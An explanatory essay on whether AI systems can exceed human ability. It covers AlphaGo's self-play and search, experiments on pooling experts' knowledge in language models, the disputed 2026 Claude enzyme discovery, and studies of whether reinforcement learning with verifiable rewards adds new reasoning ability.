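Go shows more clearly what self-play adds, because DeepMind researchers trained the same kind of network both by copying human players and by self-play. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Before 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap.

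*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a program whose training started with imitation. A 13-layer network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on KGS, a website where people play Go. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that the positions came from 100,000 games by top amateurs. On positions it had not seen in training, the network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best previous network.

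The researchers then improved a copy of this network through self-play, training it to win games rather than to predict human moves. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a win, training made all the moves the copy had played in that game more probable, and after a loss it made them less probable.

The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Both had the same structure, and the self-play network had started with the imitation network's parameters, so the difference must come from the reward for winning. An 80% winning rate corresponds to a gap of about 230 rating points, or roughly one amateur rank. The improvement was modest, and neither network was close to the best human players on its own.

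AlphaGo reached that level by adding search. The self-play network generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game, and a separate value network learned to predict the winner from them. An attempt to train the value network on human games had failed because it memorized the results of particular games. To choose a move, AlphaGo then explored possible continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

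1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves that look most promising until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. A move looks promising if earlier simulations found that it led to good positions, or if the imitation network considered it likely and the program hasn't tried it often.
2. The imitation network assigns a probability to each legal move in the new position.
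3. The value network estimates who will win from there. A faster, cruder network also plays the game out to the end, and the program combines the two results.
4. The program updates its estimate for every move on the path.

After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most often. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

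Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the imitation network, trained on human games, suggested moves for the search than when the stronger self-play network did. They thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best one. But the value network, which judged positions, worked better when trained on the self-play network's games than on the imitation network's. AlphaGo's depth therefore depended on imitation to supply plausible moves and on self-play and search to determine which of them won.

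### Move 37

Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reported that AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with several creative moves in its second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016. The most famous was move 37. In an account on Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui says that the move went against all conventional teaching and that AlphaGo calculated only a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

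AlphaGo's search explains how it could play a move to which its model of human players gave such a low probability. That probability affects how much the search explores a move at first. An untried move with a probability of 30% gets an exploration bonus 3,000 times as large as an untried move with a probability of one in ten thousand. But the bonus shrinks as the search explores the move, while the estimated chance of winning continues to count. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability.

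A pure imitator with the same probabilities would have played the move once in ten thousand such positions at a temperature of 1, and almost never at a low temperature. Skill denoising removes brilliant moves along with blunders if both are rare in human play, because the vote favors common moves regardless of their quality. AlphaGo could tell them apart because it had learned from game results which positions lead to wins.

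One famous move doesn't show how often AlphaGo departed from human play or how much it gained by doing so. Its successor provides much better evidence, because the researchers trained it without any human games.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from self-play. A single network takes a position and produces both a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 search simulations guided by the network. The search gives its own set of move probabilities, **π**, based on how often it explored each move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to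 reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner. The term with the logarithm is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's, and the last term keeps the parameters small.

Cross-entropy is also the loss that trains a language model to predict text. AlphaGo Zero therefore technically learns by imitation, but it imitates the moves it finds through its own search. These are usually better than the moves the network would choose immediately. When the network learns to choose them without search, the next search starts from a stronger network and finds better moves again. The target thus improves along with the network, unlike a fixed set of human games. To check for improvement, the researchers let a new network take over generating self-play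 games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same structure to predict human moves from the KGS games. At first this human-trained network played better. But within 24 hours the self-trained player was beating it, even though the human-trained network remained better at predicting what professionals would do:

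| | Human-trained network | Self-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Stronger at first | Stronger within 24 hours |

The self-trained network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting which of them would win. (The result for predicting winners comes from the paper's results table, but a sentence in the main text states the reverse.) Silver and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

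The comparison has limits as a test of imitation. The KGS games came from amateurs, so a network that copied the best professionals might have played better. AlphaGo Zero also learned from far more games than people had recorded on KGS. But being able to generate those games is one of the advantages of self-play, since professionals could not supply millions more.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and 29 million games, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same self-play method, but its training began with human games and it relied on hand-designed features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Master's record against professionals does show that a program that starts by imitating humans can go far beyond human ability if it then trains on wins.

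AlphaGo Zero depended heavily on search while playing. With five seconds per move, it had a rating of 5,185. When it simply played the network's most probable move, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. After forty days of self-play, the network without search played roughly as well as that earlier program did with a search across 176 graphics processors. Most of AlphaGo Zero's margin over the best human players appeared only with search.

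The program also rediscovered much of what people know about Go. In the first few hours it tried to capture stones greedily, like a human beginner. Later it found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually it preferred variations that nobody had known. Beginners soon learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

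### What Go provides that most fields lack

The method also worked in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, which applied a similar but more general algorithm to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver and colleagues say their approach is most directly suited to games in which both players can see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have three advantages that few other fields share.

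The first is exact rules. AlphaGo Zero had no human games, but it was given the complete rules of Go. It could compute which moves were legal and exactly what position each would produce, so its search could explore thousands of possible futures without mistaking the result of any move. The researchers also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, which let the program learn more from each position. A chemist planning a synthesis or an official drafting a tax law has no comparable simulator. A program that searched with an inaccurate model of chemistry could find plans that worked only in the model.

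Exact rules also let a program practice almost without limit. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games in about three days, or around 19 games a second. Someone who played five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play as many. A biologist may wait weeks for the result of one experiment, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment prevented a disease. More computing power can't shorten these delays unless a simulation can replace the experiment.

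Finally, every game ends with a definite result. The scoring rules that people use in Go can be ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so the researchers used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal system that a computer can apply to any final position. The program could then learn from millions of results without anyone having to judge who had won. But people have to judge whether a legal argument is sound or a historical explanation is convincing. A program that learns from their judgments is rewarded for what they accept, and they may reject an argument that is better than any they have seen.

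Self-play also solves the problem of getting started. Two players who move at random still produce a winner, so AlphaGo Zero received useful rewards from its first game. Its opponent improved as it did, so the games never became hopelessly hard or trivially easy. A program that wrote random symbols would practically never prove a theorem, and without any successes it would have nothing to learn from. Mathematics shares two of Go's advantages when software can check every step of a proof, but it has no opponent to keep the problems at the right difficulty.

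## Pooling specialists and joining facts across fields

The players whose games a chess model copies are all trying to do the same thing, but the people who write a language model's training text know different things, which gives the model two further ways to surpass them. It can answer each question as the relevant specialist would, which Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. It can also combine facts when no single expert knew them all, which they call skill generalization. Generalization comes closer to discovery because it can produce answers that nobody had, while selection works only if somebody in the training data already knew the answer.

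### A lawyer and a cryptographer

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer write all of a model's training text. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's. Each also writes 90% of the text in their own field, because they seldom write about the other's. At a temperature of 1, the model answers a legal question as the lawyer would nine times in ten and as the cryptographer would once in ten. It is therefore right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% of the time on legal questions, and likewise on cryptography questions.

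| | Law | Cryptography | Both fields equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| The cryptographer | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Model, if each expert writes 90% of the text in their own field | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Model, if each writes half of the text in both fields | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Model, if each writes only 10% of the text in their own field | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The model beats both experts by 28 points on the mixed test but scores 7 points below the lawyer on law. If each expert writes equally about both subjects, the model's advantage on the mixed test disappears, even though the experts know as much as before. If they mostly write about each other's subject, the model does worse than either of them.

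For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can transcend both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here *r* is the reward each expert can expect on question *x*, and *g* is each expert's share of the text about it. The expert who knows more about a question should also tend to write more about it. In the example, the lawyer leads on law by 0.7 in accuracy and 0.8 in share, which gives a product of 0.56. Both differences are negative for cryptography, so the product is again 0.56. The product would be zero if the experts had equal shares.

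The condition is necessary for transcendence but not sufficient, because each expert must also be better than the other at something. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time in both fields, the cryptographer 20% in both, and the lawyer wrote 90% of everything, the formula would still give 0.56. But the model would score 83%, below the lawyer's 90%.

At a temperature near zero, the model would match the lawyer's 90% on law, or exceed it if some of the lawyer's mistakes are random slips.

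The shares also depend on how someone words a question. A question that uses contract law terms resembles what lawyers write, so it raises the lawyer's share. The same question worded like an online argument may get the answer people give in those arguments.

### Experts in an invented world

Abreu and colleagues tested selection with facts that no model could have seen. They took a network of facts with the structure of Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones. The new network had about 25,000 people, places and things, joined by about 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Each simulated expert knew some of these facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The false answers were always of the right type, so an expert might name the wrong country but never a person in place of a country.

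The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters to serve as areas of expertise and had the experts write paragraphs about what they believed. They then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete sentences about single facts. With enough experts, the model approached perfect accuracy whether each expert knew 10% of the facts or only 1%.

The parameter α controlled how closely the experts kept to their own subjects. An expert whose accuracy in a cluster was *s* wrote down a fact from it with probability α*s* + (1 − α). Experts never wrote about clusters they knew nothing about when α was 1, but they wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up there when α was 0.8. The model's accuracy rose consistently as α increased from 0.8 to 1.

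Small differences in α can matter. Suppose that 10 of every 100 experts know a fact and always write it down, while the other 90 share one false belief about it and write that down with probability 1 − α. The truth is more common than the false belief only if 90(1 − α) is less than 10, which requires α to be above about 0.89. If only one expert in 100 knows the fact, α has to be above about 0.99. A model can learn from a very small minority of experts, but only if nearly everyone else stays quiet about the subject.

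How often that happens outside the experiment is uncertain. Few people without training write about the cohomology of sheaves, but many write about diets, so someone who wants specialist knowledge about diets from a model may need to word the question like the specialist literature.

### Joining two facts

Selection isn't enough when a question requires knowledge from two experts. Suppose someone asks which award a film's screenwriter won. One expert knows who wrote the film and another knows what that person won, but neither knows both. Abreu and colleagues call this a two-hop question.

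They trained a larger model on it, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The training text included six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-hop sentences in which both facts came from the same expert, so that the model could learn the form. They then tested it on about 65,000 two-hop questions whose facts came from different experts, and it answered 34% correctly. Ignoring the first fact and giving the most common answer of the right type would get about 20%.

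The model was nearly perfect on single facts, so it could recall both facts needed for almost every answer. But it failed to combine them about two-thirds of the time.

To explain why a model would learn to join facts, Abreu and colleagues compare two ways of storing them. One is a table with a separate entry for every two-hop fact in the training data. The other is a table of single facts that the model looks up twice, which adds a fixed amount of complexity. In the experiment, the first table would need 80,000 entries and the second about 54,500. If the added complexity is equivalent to fewer than about 25,500 entries, the second method is simpler, and it also works for combinations the model has never seen. Neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions, so with enough two-hop examples they should learn to combine facts.

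Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, although this argument, taken literally, predicts a sudden change once there are enough. Accuracy was still low when the researchers ran out of examples, which are limited because each expert knows only so many pairs of facts that connect. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised the score from 34% to 37%, while rewriting the two-hop sentences made no difference. Preliminary tests suggested that larger models would not do much better, which agrees with earlier studies.

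Writing out the intermediate step helped far more. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model first named the screenwriter and then the award. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection, because one of the experts could have answered the question at each step. Combining knowledge across fields may therefore depend less on a special ability to synthesize than on breaking a question into parts that somebody has already covered.

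These experiments cover only imitation, facts that some expert knows, and two-step chains. Abreu and colleagues exclude skill discovery from their framework. A chemist who invents a way to measure something, for instance, isn't selecting or combining facts that other chemists have already written down.

### Real models on specialists' questions

Real specialists are harder to simulate, but the science test GPQA allows a rough comparison. Specialists scored 65% on it, skilled outsiders with a search engine scored 34%, and the best GPT-4 result in 2023 was 39%. GPT-4 was far below the specialists, but it did slightly better than the outsiders in biology, physics and chemistry alike, so it already had considerable breadth.

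That had changed by the end of 2025, when developers were reporting scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. The 65% figure comes from a larger set of questions, so the exact margin can't be calculated from the two scores. Still, recent models clearly do better than a typical specialist on this kind of question in all three sciences.

This is more than the lawyer-and-cryptographer model achieves, because the specialists here were answering questions in their own fields. It still falls short of superhuman depth. The specialists' 65% is an average, and the best chemist alive might score much higher. The people who wrote the questions also already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would only show that a model can find answers that some specialist can find.

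Pooling does not explain all of the rise from 39% either. Recent models have also had extensive reinforcement learning, much of it on science and mathematics problems with checkable answers, and they write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

A discovery can have the same form as a two-hop question. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two almost unconnected groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. The other reported viscous blood, clumping platelets and constricted vessels in patients with Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in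 people with the primary form of the disease.

Swanson called this undiscovered public knowledge. Both halves had been published, but no specialist had read them together. A language model that had read everything would seem ideally placed to find more such pairs.

The AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist in an interview why models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice that two different things caused the same symptom, and would see a cure in that. *Dwarkesh’s Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the interview. Its author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and that people just hadn't asked for them, but later found this less clear and reported that Patel had received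 no good answers.

Abreu and colleagues' experiment suggests part of an answer, since their model often failed to join two facts even when asked to. Swanson also had to find the question himself. A two-hop question names the film and asks which award its screenwriter won, but nobody had told Swanson to compare fish oil with Raynaud's disease.

In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke considers other explanations. One is that a model that predicts text can only rearrange what it has seen, which he rejects because people also make new ideas by recombining old ones. Another is that good ideas come from trying things in the physical world, which a model can't do alone. He objected that mathematics needs no laboratory and that models had not produced interesting results there either. OpenAI has since announced a solution to a longstanding mathematical problem, so that objection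 is out of date. The need for physical experiments is therefore a more plausible explanation than he thought, at least for biology and medicine.

The explanation he finds most hopeful is that nobody had built the right software around the models. Developers had put great effort into tools that help models write code, but very little into tools that help them look for ideas.

Goedecke also warns against counting every novel output as a discovery. If one program generates random numbers and another checks which are prime, the pair may find a new prime, but the generator deserves no credit for understanding primes. He suspects that some research systems that attach a checker to a language model work much the same way. One study rated models' research ideas as more novel than people's, but he thought the models' ideas were mostly just more random.

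### A background search over pairs of ideas

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern Branwen describes the kind of software Goedecke thought was missing. Branwen's answer to Patel has two parts. First, a finished model doesn't learn from what it does, and he knows of no one similarly unable to form new memories who has produced a major new idea. Second, a model works only on the task in front of it, while people have unrelated thoughts when they rest or do something else, and occasionally one is valuable. A model doesn't compare fish oil with Raynaud's disease unless something in the prompt leads it to.

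Branwen proposes a daydreaming loop to supply this missing search:

1. Software draws two items at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as a shared problem or a hypothesis to test.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software adds the best results to the store, where they become material for new pairs. Developers can also train the model on them.

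The loop can find some useful ideas that combine three facts, even though it draws only two items at a time. If two of the facts already make an interesting pair, the software stores that pair and may later draw it together with the third. The loop will miss ideas that are interesting only when all three facts come together. The method also assumes that recognizing a good idea is easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than inventing it.

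Nearly all pairs are worthless. By analogy with the human brain, Branwen guesses that background thinking might cost up to 20 times as much as the work users ask for. He also guesses that a good solution might cost about 100 times as much per task as simply running the model. Few customers would pay so much for an occasional insight, so he expects developers to run the search themselves and train smaller, cheaper models on what it finds.

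The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of facts. The 54,500 facts in Abreu and colleagues' invented world form about 1.5 billion pairs. At a thousand tokens per pair, examining them all once would take 1.5 trillion tokens, and medicine contains far more facts.

The critic could be an even bigger problem. Suppose one pair in a million is valuable, and the critic accepts all of those along with 1% of the worthless ones. From 1.5 billion pairs, it would pass on about 1,500 real discoveries and 15 million false leads. Each of Swanson's suggestions took a clinical trial to check, so unless the critic rejected nearly all the bad ideas, the work saved on searching the literature would go into testing false leads instead.

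Choosing better pairs would shorten the search, but it requires judging where something interesting might lie. Branwen suspects that the most distant and least likely connections may be the important ones, which would leave no easy way to narrow the search.

### Claims of discovery since 2025

Patel's premise has become harder to defend, because companies now regularly credit models with scientific findings. In February 2025 Google introduced co-scientist, a tool for proposing hypotheses, and later that year it said one of its open Gemma models had helped find a potential new route to a cancer therapy, as Energy Daily reported. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite multi-model systems that had produced drug candidates, protein designs and hypotheses that laboratory work then confirmed.

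Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes one such project, in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 target molecules with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs from the two best models worked, though the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. Most of the targets were standard and well studied. Anthropic expected that expert protein designers using the same approach would do better than Claude. Claude was also working on a problem that people had set, so the results don't answer Patel's question about unprompted connections.

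Anthropic made the closest claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*, which it published on 23 September 2026 along with news of its own biology laboratory. It said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists have turned several of them into laboratory tools, and DNA databases contain huge numbers of others that nobody has studied. According to Yoon and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the usual software sorts such sequences by features that researchers specify in advance, so it misses oddities the researchers didn't think of. A human expert can notice an oddity but can't read millions of sequences.

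Anthropic's scientists had about 950 copies of Claude work on the problem for 21 hours, using around 210 million tokens. These agents could run software and consult databases as well as write text. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that they found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 for further analysis and narrowed those to 20.

The agents made the discovery partly by accident. Their instructions were to look for unknown partner genes beside the enzymes and didn't mention repeating DNA, according to *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, an article on the Czech site Smartmania. One agent sent another to check a stretch of DNA next to an unusual group of the enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T and noticed a short sequence repeating at regular intervals. It pointed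 out a possible resemblance to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that also has regular repeats in its DNA and that scientists have adapted to edit genes. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature and wrote a report for Anthropic's scientists.

The scientists named the system ART. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so the scientists claimed to have discovered only the repeats and a neighbouring gene for an unknown protein. Experiments suggested that the repeats produce short RNA molecules, as repeats do in CRISPR. But the gaps between ART's repeats are several times longer, and ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's DNA-cutting proteins. Nobody yet knows what ART does or whether it can edit anything.

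Some biologists thought the word "discovery" was premature. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post.

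### The Copenhagen objection

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the same system. The team had worked on it for four years but had not yet published its results, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!* in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Mestre had used Claude for much of his doctoral research and had shared unpublished material about the system with it, including drafts of his dissertation.

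He offered two explanations in a CNN story that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He said information from his work might somehow have entered Claude's training data, but he thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implied. He stressed that he couldn't show that the company had deliberately taken his work.

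Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and had not given its biologists access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's unpublished work. Independent discovery is also common in science. Hindustan Times's *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had separately described a comparable but distinct system.

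If Claude had learned about ART from Mestre's drafts, the result would be closer to skill selection, with the model repeating what one specialist knew. Yoon and colleagues have some evidence against this. The agents' records show when one of them noticed the repeats, and the researchers traced that behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that the agent recognized the pattern in the data. It's weaker evidence about why the agents chose to examine that group of enzymes, where earlier knowledge could have helped.

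Mestre's second explanation is easier to support. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that Yoon had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background chose the enzyme family, the database and the clue about neighbouring genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw a real change in how much the agents decided for themselves, because they had to judge what was interesting in the data.

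In Branwen's terms, Anthropic ran a search that models don't normally carry out, and it found something. This fits his view that discoveries were scarce partly because too little searching was done. But the search was much narrower than his loop. At a thousand tokens per pair, 210 million tokens would cover only 210,000 of the 1.5 billion pairs in the invented world, or about one in 7,000. Anthropic needed so few tokens because its scientists had already decided where to look. Swanson made his connection from the literature, while the agents examined raw DNA, although they did need knowledge from elsewhere to compare the repeats with CRISPR.

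The finding isn't good evidence of superhuman depth either. Anthropic said that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for the same analysis, so the advantage is in speed. If Mestre is right that his team found the pattern first, human specialists were able to find it too. Finkelstein thinks AI is best at searching through large amounts of material for something rare, where a student would get tired or bored, and that it does not yet produce imaginative breakthroughs.

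It's also unclear which part of Claude's training made this possible. Training on prediction alone strongly rewards detecting repeats, because a sequence that has already appeared several times is easy to predict when it starts again. The ability to work through a long task with software tools probably comes more from reinforcement learning. Running the search with both the base model and the finished one, using the same tools and the same 3,500 candidates, would help separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

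## Reasoning models: whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings it out

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. In Go, learning from wins took programs far beyond human play. Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable problems can also take language models beyond human ability, or mostly makes them more reliable at what they had already learned from human text.

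### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model whose training separates imitation from reinforcement learning unusually well. After training a model to imitate text, developers usually fine-tune it on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that middle stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

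The method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, often shortened to RLVR. Each training step went as follows:

1. Software gave the model 32 questions and collected 16 attempts at each, sampled at a temperature of 1. A short template told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
2. A program checked every attempt, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code on test cases. Correct attempts earned a reward, and so did following the template. Nothing scored the reasoning itself.
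3. The software compared each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question.
4. Training made the tokens in better-than-average attempts more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable, with limits on how far the model could change at once.

The comparison in the third step gives each attempt an advantage, *A*. If the rewards for one question are r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of attempt *i* is

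$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Leave aside the reward for the template, and suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each of them has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong attempt has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success gets a much stronger push. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

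DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The model's score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%, another example of denoising, here applied to the model's own mistakes. These scores were far above the average competitor's, but beating the average competitor isn't enough to show superhuman depth.

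The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although it wasn't rewarded for length. Longer answers give the network more forward passes, so part of the improvement came from more computation per problem. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training, answer length and accuracy both jumped. The model increasingly checked its steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one point suddenly began to write "wait" much more often.

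R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no human solutions, so its results show that rewards alone can greatly raise a model's score. But the base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning gave it new abilities or taught it to use old ones consistently.

The later DeepSeek-R1 is less useful for this question. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek-AI added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, followed by more rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning. The company found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its performance.

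### One attempt or 256

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 1% to 60%, the model may still be producing a solution that it could produce before.

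| Chance per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.026% | 0.10% |
| One in a billion | 0.0000016% | 0.000026% | 0.00010% |

The bottom row shows the limit of this reasoning. A solution with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt would take about 700 million attempts to have an even chance of appearing. Even if R1-Zero had used all 5.3 million of its training attempts on that one problem, it would have had only a 0.5% chance of finding the solution. If training makes such a solution routine, it is misleading to say that the base model already had the ability just because it gives almost every possible text, including proofs, some tiny probability.

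The dispute is therefore about where on this scale the base model's chances lie before training.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts, temperature and maximum length, and let them try each problem up to 128 times on some tests and 1,024 times on others.

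The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually passed them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

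The trained model could fall behind the original at some values of *k* only if training had made it worse at some problems. Yue and colleagues found that after training, more problems had accuracy close to 100%, but more also had accuracy of zero. A likely explanation is that training shifts probability toward approaches that often succeed and away from unusual ones that a few problems need.

They also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems and tracked one model's progress. The table shows its scores on 821 similar problems it had not trained on and on MATH500, an easier test.

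| Training steps | New competition problems, 1 attempt | New competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for almost two-thirds of the final score on the new competition problems when the model gets one attempt at each problem, but for none of it when the model gets 256.

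The base model doesn't always win when both models get many attempts. After 150 training steps, the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH500 even at 256 attempts. Of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, one finished marginally above the base model on all three sets of problems. Its lead on the new competition problems was 0.6 points, or about five problems out of 821, which could be chance. Their results support near equality between the two models after moderate training and a decline in the trained model after more.

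In the same experiment, the base model could solve 69.1% of the new problems within 256 attempts, but no RLVR algorithm produced a model that solved more than about 28% in one attempt within 150 training steps. Even if RLVR can't take a model beyond what its base model can already solve, training could still more than double the share of problems solved in one attempt.

### Lucky guesses and small experiments

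Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with accuracy below 5%. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. They couldn't decide whether its reasoning was valid for one, but found at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The trained model had sound solutions to four of six.

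These numbers are small, but the programming results support them, because code almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. In one range of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the starting model hadn't solved. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the result shows what reinforcement learning added to that model, not to a base model.

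That one extra problem also shows how hard it is to prove that an ability is new. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. The model may therefore have been able to solve a problem that it never solved, and a problem that it solved once before training and never afterwards may have become only slightly harder for it.

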